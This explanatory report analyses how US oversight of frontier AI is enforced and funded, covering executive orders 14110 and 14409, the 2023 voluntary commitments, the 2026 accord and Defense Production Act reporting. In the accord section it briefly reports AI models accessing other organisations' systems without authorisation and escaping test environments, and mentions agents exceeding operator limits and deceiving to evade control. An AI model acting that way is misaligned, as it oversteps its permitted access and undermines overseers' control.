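# Enforcement and Funding of AI Oversight in the United States: Voluntary Commitments, Missing Penalties and Annual Appropriations

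## The orders, pledges and agencies involved

Federal oversight of advanced artificial intelligence in the United States depends largely on the consent of the companies involved. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have promised to test those models, report on them and let government specialists examine them, often before release. Congress has passed no general law requiring them to do so. Presidents Biden and Trump relied instead on executive orders and public pledges from company leaders. A small testing center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory, does much of the checking.

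How much weight any of these arrangements can bear depends first on its legal form.

### Orders, statutes, regulations and pledges

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Orders are numbered, cite the authority under which the president acts and appear in the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* entry on a 2025 science initiative. Agency officials have to carry out an order because they work for the president, but to require something of a private company, the president needs a power that some other law already provides. The Supreme Court settled the point in 1952, when it ruled against President Truman's order to seize most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War and held that the authority for such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution.

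In practice, an executive order reaches companies through existing statutes. Biden's 2023 order, for example, based its reporting requirement on a statute that lets the president demand information from industry. The president may also set priorities for prosecutors. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order created no new crime and relied on existing hacking and fraud statutes.

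A minor order of September 29, 2026 shows the limits of presidential orders. Trump directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the instruction covers websites, letters, reports and other non-statutory documents. The order could not change existing legal definitions, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*, and Trump's own definition of the new term refers back to the definition of artificial intelligence that Congress had enacted. It could not bind the states either, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to keep California's agencies writing "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would also ignore the new term. Use was inconsistent even within the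 executive branch, where Giella found a State Department page that used "Super Intelligence" once and "AI" four times.

A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress enacts over a veto. It can bind companies directly, create a regulator and set fines. An agency writes a regulation under power that a statute delegates, usually after publishing a draft and taking public comments. A valid regulation also legally binds companies, but the agency cannot go beyond what the statute allows, including on penalties.

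A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law requires it to make or keep. A testing agreement is a negotiated arrangement under which a developer lets a government body evaluate its models. It is more formal than a voluntary commitment and may include detailed terms on access and secrecy, but the developer still chooses whether to sign.

These forms also differ in how long they last. Congress must pass a new statute to undo an old one. An agency that wants to withdraw a regulation must normally repeat the draft and comment process, then defend the change in court if someone sues. A president can cancel a predecessor's order alone, as early as the first day in office. Biden's main AI order lasted about fifteen months. Revoking an order does not automatically end everything officials built while it was in force, though. The testing center was created in the weeks after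 Biden's order and survived its revocation, with a new name and a different mission.

### Authorization and appropriation

An authorization is a statute that creates a body or program and may set a ceiling on its spending. It provides no money, so a program can be legally established and still have no funding.

An appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend a stated sum, usually for a single fiscal year. The federal fiscal year starts on October 1, and when it ends, Congress has to vote again. A president cannot provide the money by order, so Trump's June 2026 order includes the customary clause that agencies are to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations".

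### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- July 21, 2023: Biden announces voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, among them security testing before release, in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, join on September 12, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023).
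- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) of AI. It gives NIST 270 days to produce guidelines for safe development and testing, and it puts a reporting duty on developers of the most powerful models.
- November 2023: The Commerce Department, at Biden's direction, creates the US AI Safety Institute, as Mitchell (2026) recounts in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.
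- January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order, which he later describes, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". His replacement order gives White House advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.
- June 3, 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turns the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The center stays inside the standards laboratory, as NIST (2025) confirmed that month.
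- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets agencies to design a voluntary framework for government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities before their wider release.
- September 29, 2026: Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, which Trump calls "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The order on the term "Super Intelligence" follows the same day.
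- By October 16, 2026: The center has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name it bears as co-author of NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

Two presidents with opposite views of regulation used much the same tools, and both left legislation for later. When Biden's officials announced the 2023 pledges, they also promised to pursue "bipartisan legislation". The 2026 accord includes the remark that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. Congress enacted no such law in the more than three years between the two documents.

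### What the testing center does

The center has had three names in three years, and the changes reflect what each administration wanted from it. Biden's Commerce Department put "safety" in the title. Lutnick removed it, saying in remarks Mitchell quotes that national security had for too long been a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The ease of that change matters more than the wording. The department had founded the institute without a statute from Congress, so a later secretary could recast it without one.

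NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the center as industry's main point of contact within the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. The center's staff help write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards. They also make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on what the page calls "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

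Much of the center's remit concerns other countries. It assesses the capabilities of American and rival AI systems, tracks the adoption of foreign ones, and looks for backdoors and other hidden behavior in adversaries' systems. It also represents American interests abroad. That task includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is an odd duty for a body that outsiders often take for a safety regulator.

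The center is not a regulator, because its mandate gives it no power to compel developers to hand over models, grant or withhold licenses, or impose fines. At an awards ceremony on May 27, 2025, a week before the renaming, Lutnick said that people wanted a place to go to ask whether a model was safe, but "we're not going to regulate it." He said the aim was to strengthen voluntary models. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reprinted his remarks.

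The center cannot compel companies to let it test their models, and this limits it most with unreleased models. Testing before release is meant for these models, but the center needs an American company's permission to test one on the company's servers. Anyone can download and run a model released with open weights, so the center could assess one recent example, GLM-5.2, without permission from Z.ai, the Chinese company that released it in June 2026.

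The October 2026 guidance is also voluntary. NIST's center wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects classified systems, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. The guidance lists ten practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that breach the limits their operators set. The ninth practice is to notify the government.

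Other agencies also test models, sometimes in a role senior to the center's. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA uses a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA jointly lead the design of the framework for developers, and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, has a consulting role. A company that wants to cooperate may therefore deal with several agencies, and the one responsible for a given test, which may not be NIST, depends on the order in question.

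The Commerce Department first chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as the center's director, but changed course while he was still joining and in April 2026 picked Chris Fall, a former Energy Department science official, Mitchell reported. By November the center had no permanent leader. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it was "tiny" and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised doubts about their independence. The broad mandate on NIST's page gives little indication of how much testing a staff in that position can do.

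### Two questions for any arrangement

To judge whether an order or pledge of this kind will have any effect, a reader can start by asking what happens if a company declines. There should be a consequence, an official who can impose it and a statute that lets the official do so. If any of the three is missing, there is an enforcement gap between what the document calls for and what anyone can make a company do. Companies may still cooperate for reasons such as reputation, government contracts or real concern about the risks, but those reasons can change while the text stays the same.

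Another question is who pays for the checks. If a federal laboratory does them, the funding should be traceable to an appropriation with a stated amount and expiry date. If an outside auditor does them, as the September accord envisages, the company under audit may well pay, which gives the auditor an interest in keeping it as a client. A company can agree to every test in an order and still go unexamined because the government has too few people to run them.

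## Reading an order or pledge for what it requires

Whether a developer can refuse a test usually depends on a few words in the order or pledge, which short summaries tend to omit. Neither the September accord nor Executive Order 14409 legally requires a developer to undergo testing. Yet Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says the accord "mandates" four layers of controls at each company, and Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls the order the administration's "most significant step toward federal oversight" of AI. Readers can check what either document requires by asking seven questions of its text, clause by clause.

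1. Who has to act? The grammatical subject of a clause is often an agency, even where the clause is about companies.
2. What is the verb? In federal drafting, "shall" imposes a duty and "may" gives permission. Pledges rely on verbs such as "commit to", "work toward" and "aim to", which create no legal duty by themselves.
3. What triggers the duty? It may be a date, a planned release, a level of capability or an official's decision. A company that judges for itself whether the trigger has occurred can conclude that it has not.
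4. What legal power does the text cite? A serious attempt to put a duty on a private company will normally cite a statute by section.
5. Who checks? A checker needs access to the evidence and somebody outside the company to report to.
6. What follows a refusal? Look for a fine, a lost license or contract, or a court order, and for the official who can impose it.
7. What do the closing provisions take back? Orders usually end with standard clauses on money, existing law and lawsuits, and these can weaken everything above them.

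An early answer can settle the later ones. Where no company has to act, there is no point in hunting for the fine.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump issued the order under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", the general wording that opens most executive orders. The Federal Register text cites only four statutory provisions: one that defines national security systems and three criminal laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. None of them lets a president demand a model or a test result from a developer, whereas Biden's 2023 order cited a statute for its reporting requirement. Judging by legal authority alone, this order probably directs officials and asks companies to cooperate voluntarily.

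Section 2 fits that expectation, since every paragraph contains the word "shall" with an official or a government body as its subject. By July 2, 2026, 30 days after signing, the Secretary of War had to prioritize the defense of the department's own information systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security had to issue directives on civilian federal systems, and the Treasury Secretary had to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The personnel office had 60 days to expand a hiring program for cybersecurity specialists.

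The section requires less of AI companies than some of its phrases suggest. CISA's "Binding Operational Directives" bind only civilian federal agencies, and AI companies join the clearinghouse only in "voluntary collaboration". Officials must also "facilitate access" to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, for users such as rural hospitals and community banks, but the order gives officials no way to obtain a model from a developer that withholds it.

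Section 3 requires agencies to act but leaves participation optional for developers. By August 1, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, the NSA and CISA "shall" develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The same agencies "shall" "design a voluntary framework" through which developers "would be able to" cooperate. A developer could ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model. It could also give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners.

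The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered two days, or none, would stay within the wording. The period ends at the release to trusted partners, which normally comes before general release, so officials could see a model more than 30 days before general release.

The trigger is hard for outsiders to verify because the NSA's process is classified and the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". For a model still in development, section 3(b) provides for the developer to approach the government. If the developer does not do so, officials have no agreed way to examine the model before its release.

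An earlier draft of the order reportedly would have asked for access for up to 90 days. Trump pulled it on May 21 after reportedly worrying that it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors, according to Arnold & Porter, and Politico published the draft the next day. In PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, consultant Craig McDonogh attributes the delay to pushback from industry figures, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI. Evaluators can do much less in 30 days than in 90, but the cut matters less to the question of obligation because a developer can decline to give any access at all.

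Section 3(c) rules out the strictest reading by providing that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The clause limits only the authority agencies can draw from section 3, so Congress remains free to pass a licensing law. The clause also doesn't list mandatory reporting or testing, but that omission gives agencies little added authority because section 3 creates no such duties and cites no statute that would support them.

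Arnold & Porter's lawyers found nothing in the order about what happens to a developer that stays out, and they think this omission could leave agencies room to create incentives for taking part. They also warn that standards from a voluntary scheme may reappear in later regulations or government contracts. A company's counsel has good reason to take that warning seriously, but under the order as written, any pressure on developers has to come from a later decision.

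Section 4, on AI-assisted hacking, does have a means of enforcement. The Attorney General "shall prioritize" such cases, existing statutes set fines and prison terms, and federal prosecutors take offenders to court. But the section targets hackers, and a developer commits none of these crimes by refusing a test.

The closing provisions in section 5 weaken even the instructions to agencies. Officials must act "consistent with applicable law" and only as far as appropriations allow, so an agency short of money can give that as its reason for missing a deadline. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government, its officers or anyone else. If the agencies had let August 1 pass without designing a framework, neither a hospital hoping for better protection nor a developer hoping for clear rules could have sued them for breaching the order,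 and it would have been up to the president to enforce it. Similar clauses appear in almost every executive order, so they don't show that this one was half-hearted. The only cost the order assigns to a particular department is that of publishing the order, which the Department of War pays.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In the 2023 commitments, companies are the subject of nearly every sentence and the government hardly appears. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, in the version for the companies that joined in September 2023, contains eight promises:

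- to test models for dangerous capabilities, using both staff and outside experts, a practice known as red-teaming;
- to work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and with governments;
- to protect unreleased model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model;
- to reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
- to develop ways for people to recognize AI-generated audio and images;
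- to publish reports on each significant new model;
- to prioritize research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
- to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

The verbs vary in strength. The companies "commit to publish" reports covering the safety evaluations they conducted, the model's significant limitations and the results of adversarial tests, except for details too dangerous to disclose. An outsider can check whether such a report exists and what it covers. Elsewhere the companies commit "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and a breach of that commitment would be hard to show.

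The scope clause limits how much the stronger promises require. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model" the company has produced. A company could therefore release a smaller system to hundreds of millions of people without having to keep the promises on testing and reporting. The company itself also judges which of its models is more powerful. The July version, for the first seven signatories, compared new models with the most advanced in the whole industry, so a company behind its rivals could release its best model yet without being covered.

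The testing and reporting promises apply to public releases. A model that a company uses only internally triggers neither, although the promise to protect unreleased weights still covers it.

The pledge does not name anyone to check compliance. The companies agree to use "independent domain experts" for red-teaming, but they choose the experts. They also agree to engage with governments "as appropriate", which gives officials no right to see a model. The pledge contains no penalty, so a company that broke every promise in it would face only public opinion and whatever other laws applied.

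The companies also "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. Congress has passed no general law of that kind, so on the most natural reading the commitments still apply. But the text does not specify whose regulations count, so a company could argue that the European Union's AI Act or California's law on frontier developers has already ended its commitments.

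### The accord of September 29, 2026

Reports use two titles for the 2026 accord, so anyone looking for it needs both. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while other reports call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

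Five company heads signed the accord alongside Trump: Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed. Five of the six companies had already joined the 2023 commitments. A pledge covers only those who make it, so the accord does not cover Amazon, Microsoft or Inflection, which were among the first to sign in 2023.

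Under the first of the four steps quoted by Free Press Journal, a company is to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment. Alignment means roughly whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended. The monitoring covers areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company is to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That wording followed a series of incidents. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organizations' systems without authorization, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed models reaching beyond their test environments.

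An internal team then makes sure these controls work and someone fixes any problems. The third step is to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses the same controls. Lastly, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the staff who run the controls, the internal team, and the external auditor or evaluator, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

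The accord goes further than the 2023 text in one respect. Its monitoring starts during training, so it covers even models that are not meant for public release. But the 2023 signatories promised public reports, while under the accord's four steps every report goes to a committee of the company's own board, with no copy for the government or the public.

There is also no stated consequence for a company that skips a step. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump's phrase "morally binding" has no legal effect, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who stood beside him, described the document as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump on what would keep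 the companies honest: "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake". He added that they would be "policing each other".

Competitors have a motive to expose one another, but it is less clear how they would find anything out, since each company's audit reports go to its own board. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which may give them some view of each other's methods. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", which is roughly what the accord expects outside auditors to do.

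Zuckerberg made the best argument for the accord, telling reporters that "this is a start" and that the companies would do more. Companies can set up a voluntary system in months, and Congress might later write whatever works into law. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected that approach in remarks to NPR that Duball quotes. He argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks. The two disagree about whether companies will maintain costly controls when nothing in the accord stops them or their rivals from dropping them.

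### Overseers, auditors and deadlines since September

At the signing, Trump also promised some oversight from outside the companies. Rugaber and colleagues reported that he suggested a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), more cautiously described him as considering a ten-person board and noted that he named no potential members.

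On October 4, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. According to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026), Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

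All six hold government office, so the group is independent of the companies on paper. Its announced job differs from the one Trump described in September, when he wrote that the force would keep America in the lead and "coordinate the Federal Government's engagement" with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. He did not mention checking compliance with the accord. Clayton knows a stronger arrangement from his time as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces rules, grounded in statute, on the independence of the accountants who audit public companies. His task force has no comparable statute for AI audits.

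The accord itself contained no dates. The task force obtained some on December 3, when its members met the six companies, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance.

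These dates are an improvement, because on January 1 anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. The companies agreed to "form" a team and "hire" an auditor, but the White House wrote only that they "will aim to" hold the board meeting, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The pledges also remain voluntary, so a company that misses a date faces no stated consequence.

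The December commitments do not name an auditing firm or set qualifications for one. A month earlier, Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, had written that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigor. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who can do them, but the text supports her reading. The third step asks only for an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and the December deadlines add no definition.

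### Where each text leaves a blank

The table applies the same questions to all three texts. Executive Order 14409 takes up three rows because its clauses address different people.

| Text | Who acts, and the verb | Who checks | Stated consequence of refusal | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409, tasks for agencies | Officials "shall" | The president | None | Duty without a penalty |
| Order 14409, access to models | Developers "would be able to" | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | None | No duty |
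| Order 14409, computer crime | Attorney General "shall prioritize" | Prosecutors and courts | For intruders, fines or prison under existing statutes | None, but refusing a test is no crime |
| 2023 commitments | Companies "commit to" | Nobody named | None | No duty |
| 2026 accord, with its December deadlines | Companies "implement", "hire", "aim to" | An auditor the company hires, and its own board | None | No duty |

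The last column separates problems that people often lump together as weak enforcement. Where there is no duty, a company that refuses has broken no rule, and a larger enforcement budget would not help until someone creates the duty. None of the table's clauses about what developers should do creates a duty for them. This is easy to overlook in Executive Order 14409 because the word "shall" occurs so often.

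A duty can be binding even if the law sets no penalty for ignoring it. The agencies' deadlines under the order are duties of this kind. The lack of a penalty may matter little for officials, since they work for the president and can lose their jobs. Companies have no such superior, and if Congress required developers to submit to testing without setting a penalty, a court might still order a company to comply, but only if someone had the standing and the motive to sue.

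A penalty may lack an enforcer because the responsible agency lacks staff or access to the evidence, or because its leaders don't want the case. None of the three texts has this problem, because none contains a penalty for developers, but it could arise under other laws. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, and a promise that a company publicizes and then breaks may count as deception. Yet when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC, as Duball noticed. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has since become a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the December deadlines with the companies. That position may make it easier for him to spot a broken promise, but he would then have to bring a case over commitments that his own task force had helped arrange.

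## Tracing a reporting duty to its legal authority: the 2023 order

None of the three texts discussed so far places a duty on a developer. Biden tried to impose one with Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from the companies training the largest models, and cited the statute that was supposed to make the requirement binding. Whether a company could lawfully have refused depends on what the section covered, how far the statute reaches, and what the department had done before Trump revoked the order.

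### Who had to report, and on what

Section 4.2(a) of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to "require" reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" dual-use foundation models. The Secretary also had to require reports from any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster.

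The White House order defined a dual-use foundation model as one with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), broad training data and many possible uses. The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards meant to stop users from reaching these dangerous abilities.

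Nobody can confidently apply that definition to a model before training, because the model's abilities become clear only during and after training. Section 4.2(b) therefore set interim triggers based on computing power, which a developer can work out before it starts. These triggers were to apply until the Secretary defined better ones.

| Covered | Interim trigger | Content of the report |
|---|---|---|
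| AI models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training | Training plans and security, control of the weights, red-team results |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | The same |
| Computing clusters | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second in one data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | Existence, location and total computing power |

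Developers had to keep their reports up to date. The reports had to cover current and planned training, who owned and held the model's weights, and the physical and digital protections against theft. They also had to include test results, based on red-teaming guidance that the order had asked NIST to write. Until that guidance existed, a company had to report the results of any red-teaming it had done on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

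Section 4.2 required companies to report test results but did not require them to run tests, so a company that had never checked whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon had nothing to report. The section also did not let the department hold back a model that did badly. In an interview for *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024), Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, described something stricter than what section 4.2 required. He said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies "need to meet that bar".

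### How big a model the threshold caught

The usual estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

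Consider a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the published figures for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in July 2024:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is 38% of the threshold, so the developer did not have to report the model under the interim test, even though it had many times the parameters that the order's definition required. To exceed the threshold, a developer would have had to train a model of that size on about 41 trillion tokens, or one with nearly 1.1 trillion parameters on the same data. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, so a model with 10 billion parameters would have exceeded it after about 1.7 trillion tokens.

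The cluster threshold roughly matches the model threshold. A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, running at that speed, would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or between 11 and 12 days. Real training runs use perhaps 40% of the maximum, so the same work would take about a month. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so such a cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them. In effect, the order required a report from anyone able to train a covered model in about a month, whether or not they planned to.

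A fixed computing threshold spares universities and small firms from reporting, and it leaves companies little room to argue about whether their own models are dangerous. But computing power is only a rough proxy for capability, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of it. The order therefore required the Secretary to update the conditions regularly.

### The Defense Production Act and its penalties

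Section 4.2(a) cites the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950 to equip the country for the Korean War. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the Act's three surviving parts. Title I lets the president make companies put government contracts ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and other incentives to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers.

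The reporting duty depended on one of those other powers, section 705 of the act. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. In 2003 Congress added that this power includes industry studies of how well the country's industrial base can support national defense. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has long used it to survey manufacturers. An official must first define the scope and purpose of an inquiry, and the government must make sure no federal agency already has adequate data.

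Anyone who willfully fails to comply with section 705, or with a rule or order under it, commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine was $1,000 until Congress raised it in 1992. Even the current maximum is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so the act's civil remedy may matter more. Under section 706, the president can ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court "shall" grant an order once the president shows a violation. A company that defied the order would risk punishment for contempt.

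Section 4.2 specifies no fine or prison term and does not refer to section 705 by number. The omission did not cancel the penalties, because a president cannot repeal part of a statute by leaving it out of an order. By contrast, an emergency-management regulation under the same act, eCFR's *Violations, penalties, and remedies*, states the maximum fine and prison term and lists section 705 among the provisions whose willful violation is a crime.

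A bigger difficulty for a prosecutor was that Section 4.2 was addressed to the Secretary of Commerce, so a company's duty began only when the department sent it a demand or issued a regulation. Before then, a company could plausibly have replied that it had not refused anything. A company that ignored a proper demand would have been in real legal danger if the act covered what the department asked for.

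For cloud companies, the same section relied on another law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Secretary was to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking. This part of the order named the legal instrument that would bind companies, whereas section 4.2(a) provided only that the Secretary "shall require" reports from developers, without specifying how.

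### Whether the act reaches safety tests

Critics of the order objected that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to get goods produced, and that the act gives no general power to supervise the safety of a new technology. The wording of section 705 partly supports them. It lets the president collect information that is "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the act, whose main programs are priority contracts and financial incentives, and Biden was using neither for frontier models. The sentence on industry studies gives the government only limited support, because a study of industrial capacity would normally cover what companies can make and how fast, not whether a chatbot makes biological weapons easier to produce. A permanent duty to report also looks more like regulation than like a study.

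Recent Supreme Court decisions would have strengthened the objection. Since 2022 the Court has required clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

Critics can also point to the law's longer history. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that a law for wartime mobilization has become a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" under presidents of both parties. Grabow is mainly concerned with subsidies, but the worry that the meaning of "national defense" keeps widening also applies to AI reports.

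The government's best reply is that Congress broadened the act's definition of national defense. Levin (2025), in written testimony to a House committee, lists this change among the amendments to the act and notes that it expanded the purposes for which presidents may use the act's powers. The definition now covers the protection of critical infrastructure, which explains why section 4.2 mentions infrastructure alongside defense. Section 705 also leaves it to the president's "discretion" what information is necessary or appropriate. The order demanded only information and didn't cap the size of models or require a license, so a court might have found the power much less dramatic than its critics suggested.

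Presidents have used the act for purposes far from munitions. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* gives the delivery of baby formula as an example, and Congress has kept renewing the law. This history shows that Congress tolerates a broad idea of national defense, but it mostly concerns contracts and production, so it is little help in determining whether section 705 covers the results of safety tests.

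The objection is stronger against some parts of the duty than others. The location and capacity of a computing cluster are ordinary subjects for an industrial survey. The protection of model weights is close to an ordinary subject, since the government has an obvious defense interest in whether a foreign state could steal them. Test results on software exploits also have a plausible link to defense. Results on self-replication would probably have been the hardest to justify. A judge could have struck down the requirement to report those and upheld the others, but no court ruled on any of them while the order was in force.

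### From the first demands to the revocation

The Secretary's 90-day deadline was January 28, 2024. Boak reported the next day that the administration would start to implement the requirement, and that the companies had committed to a set of categories for their safety tests. NIST was still working on a common standard, so two companies could have run very different tests and reported them under the same category. Officials would have had trouble comparing the results.

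The Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey in 2024, then in September proposed a regulation to give the reporting duty a firmer basis. Companies would notify the bureau every quarter if they had carried out a covered activity or planned one within the next six months, and the bureau would then send them questions to answer. The proposal kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for models and raised the networking speed in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It would have added the duty to the bureau's existing rules on industrial surveys, which already specify the consequences of not answering, so it would have supplied much of what section 4.2 left out.

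The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. The bureau never issued a final rule. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148. The notes in the U.S. Code place the revocation in section 2(ggg), one entry in a list of dozens of revoked orders.

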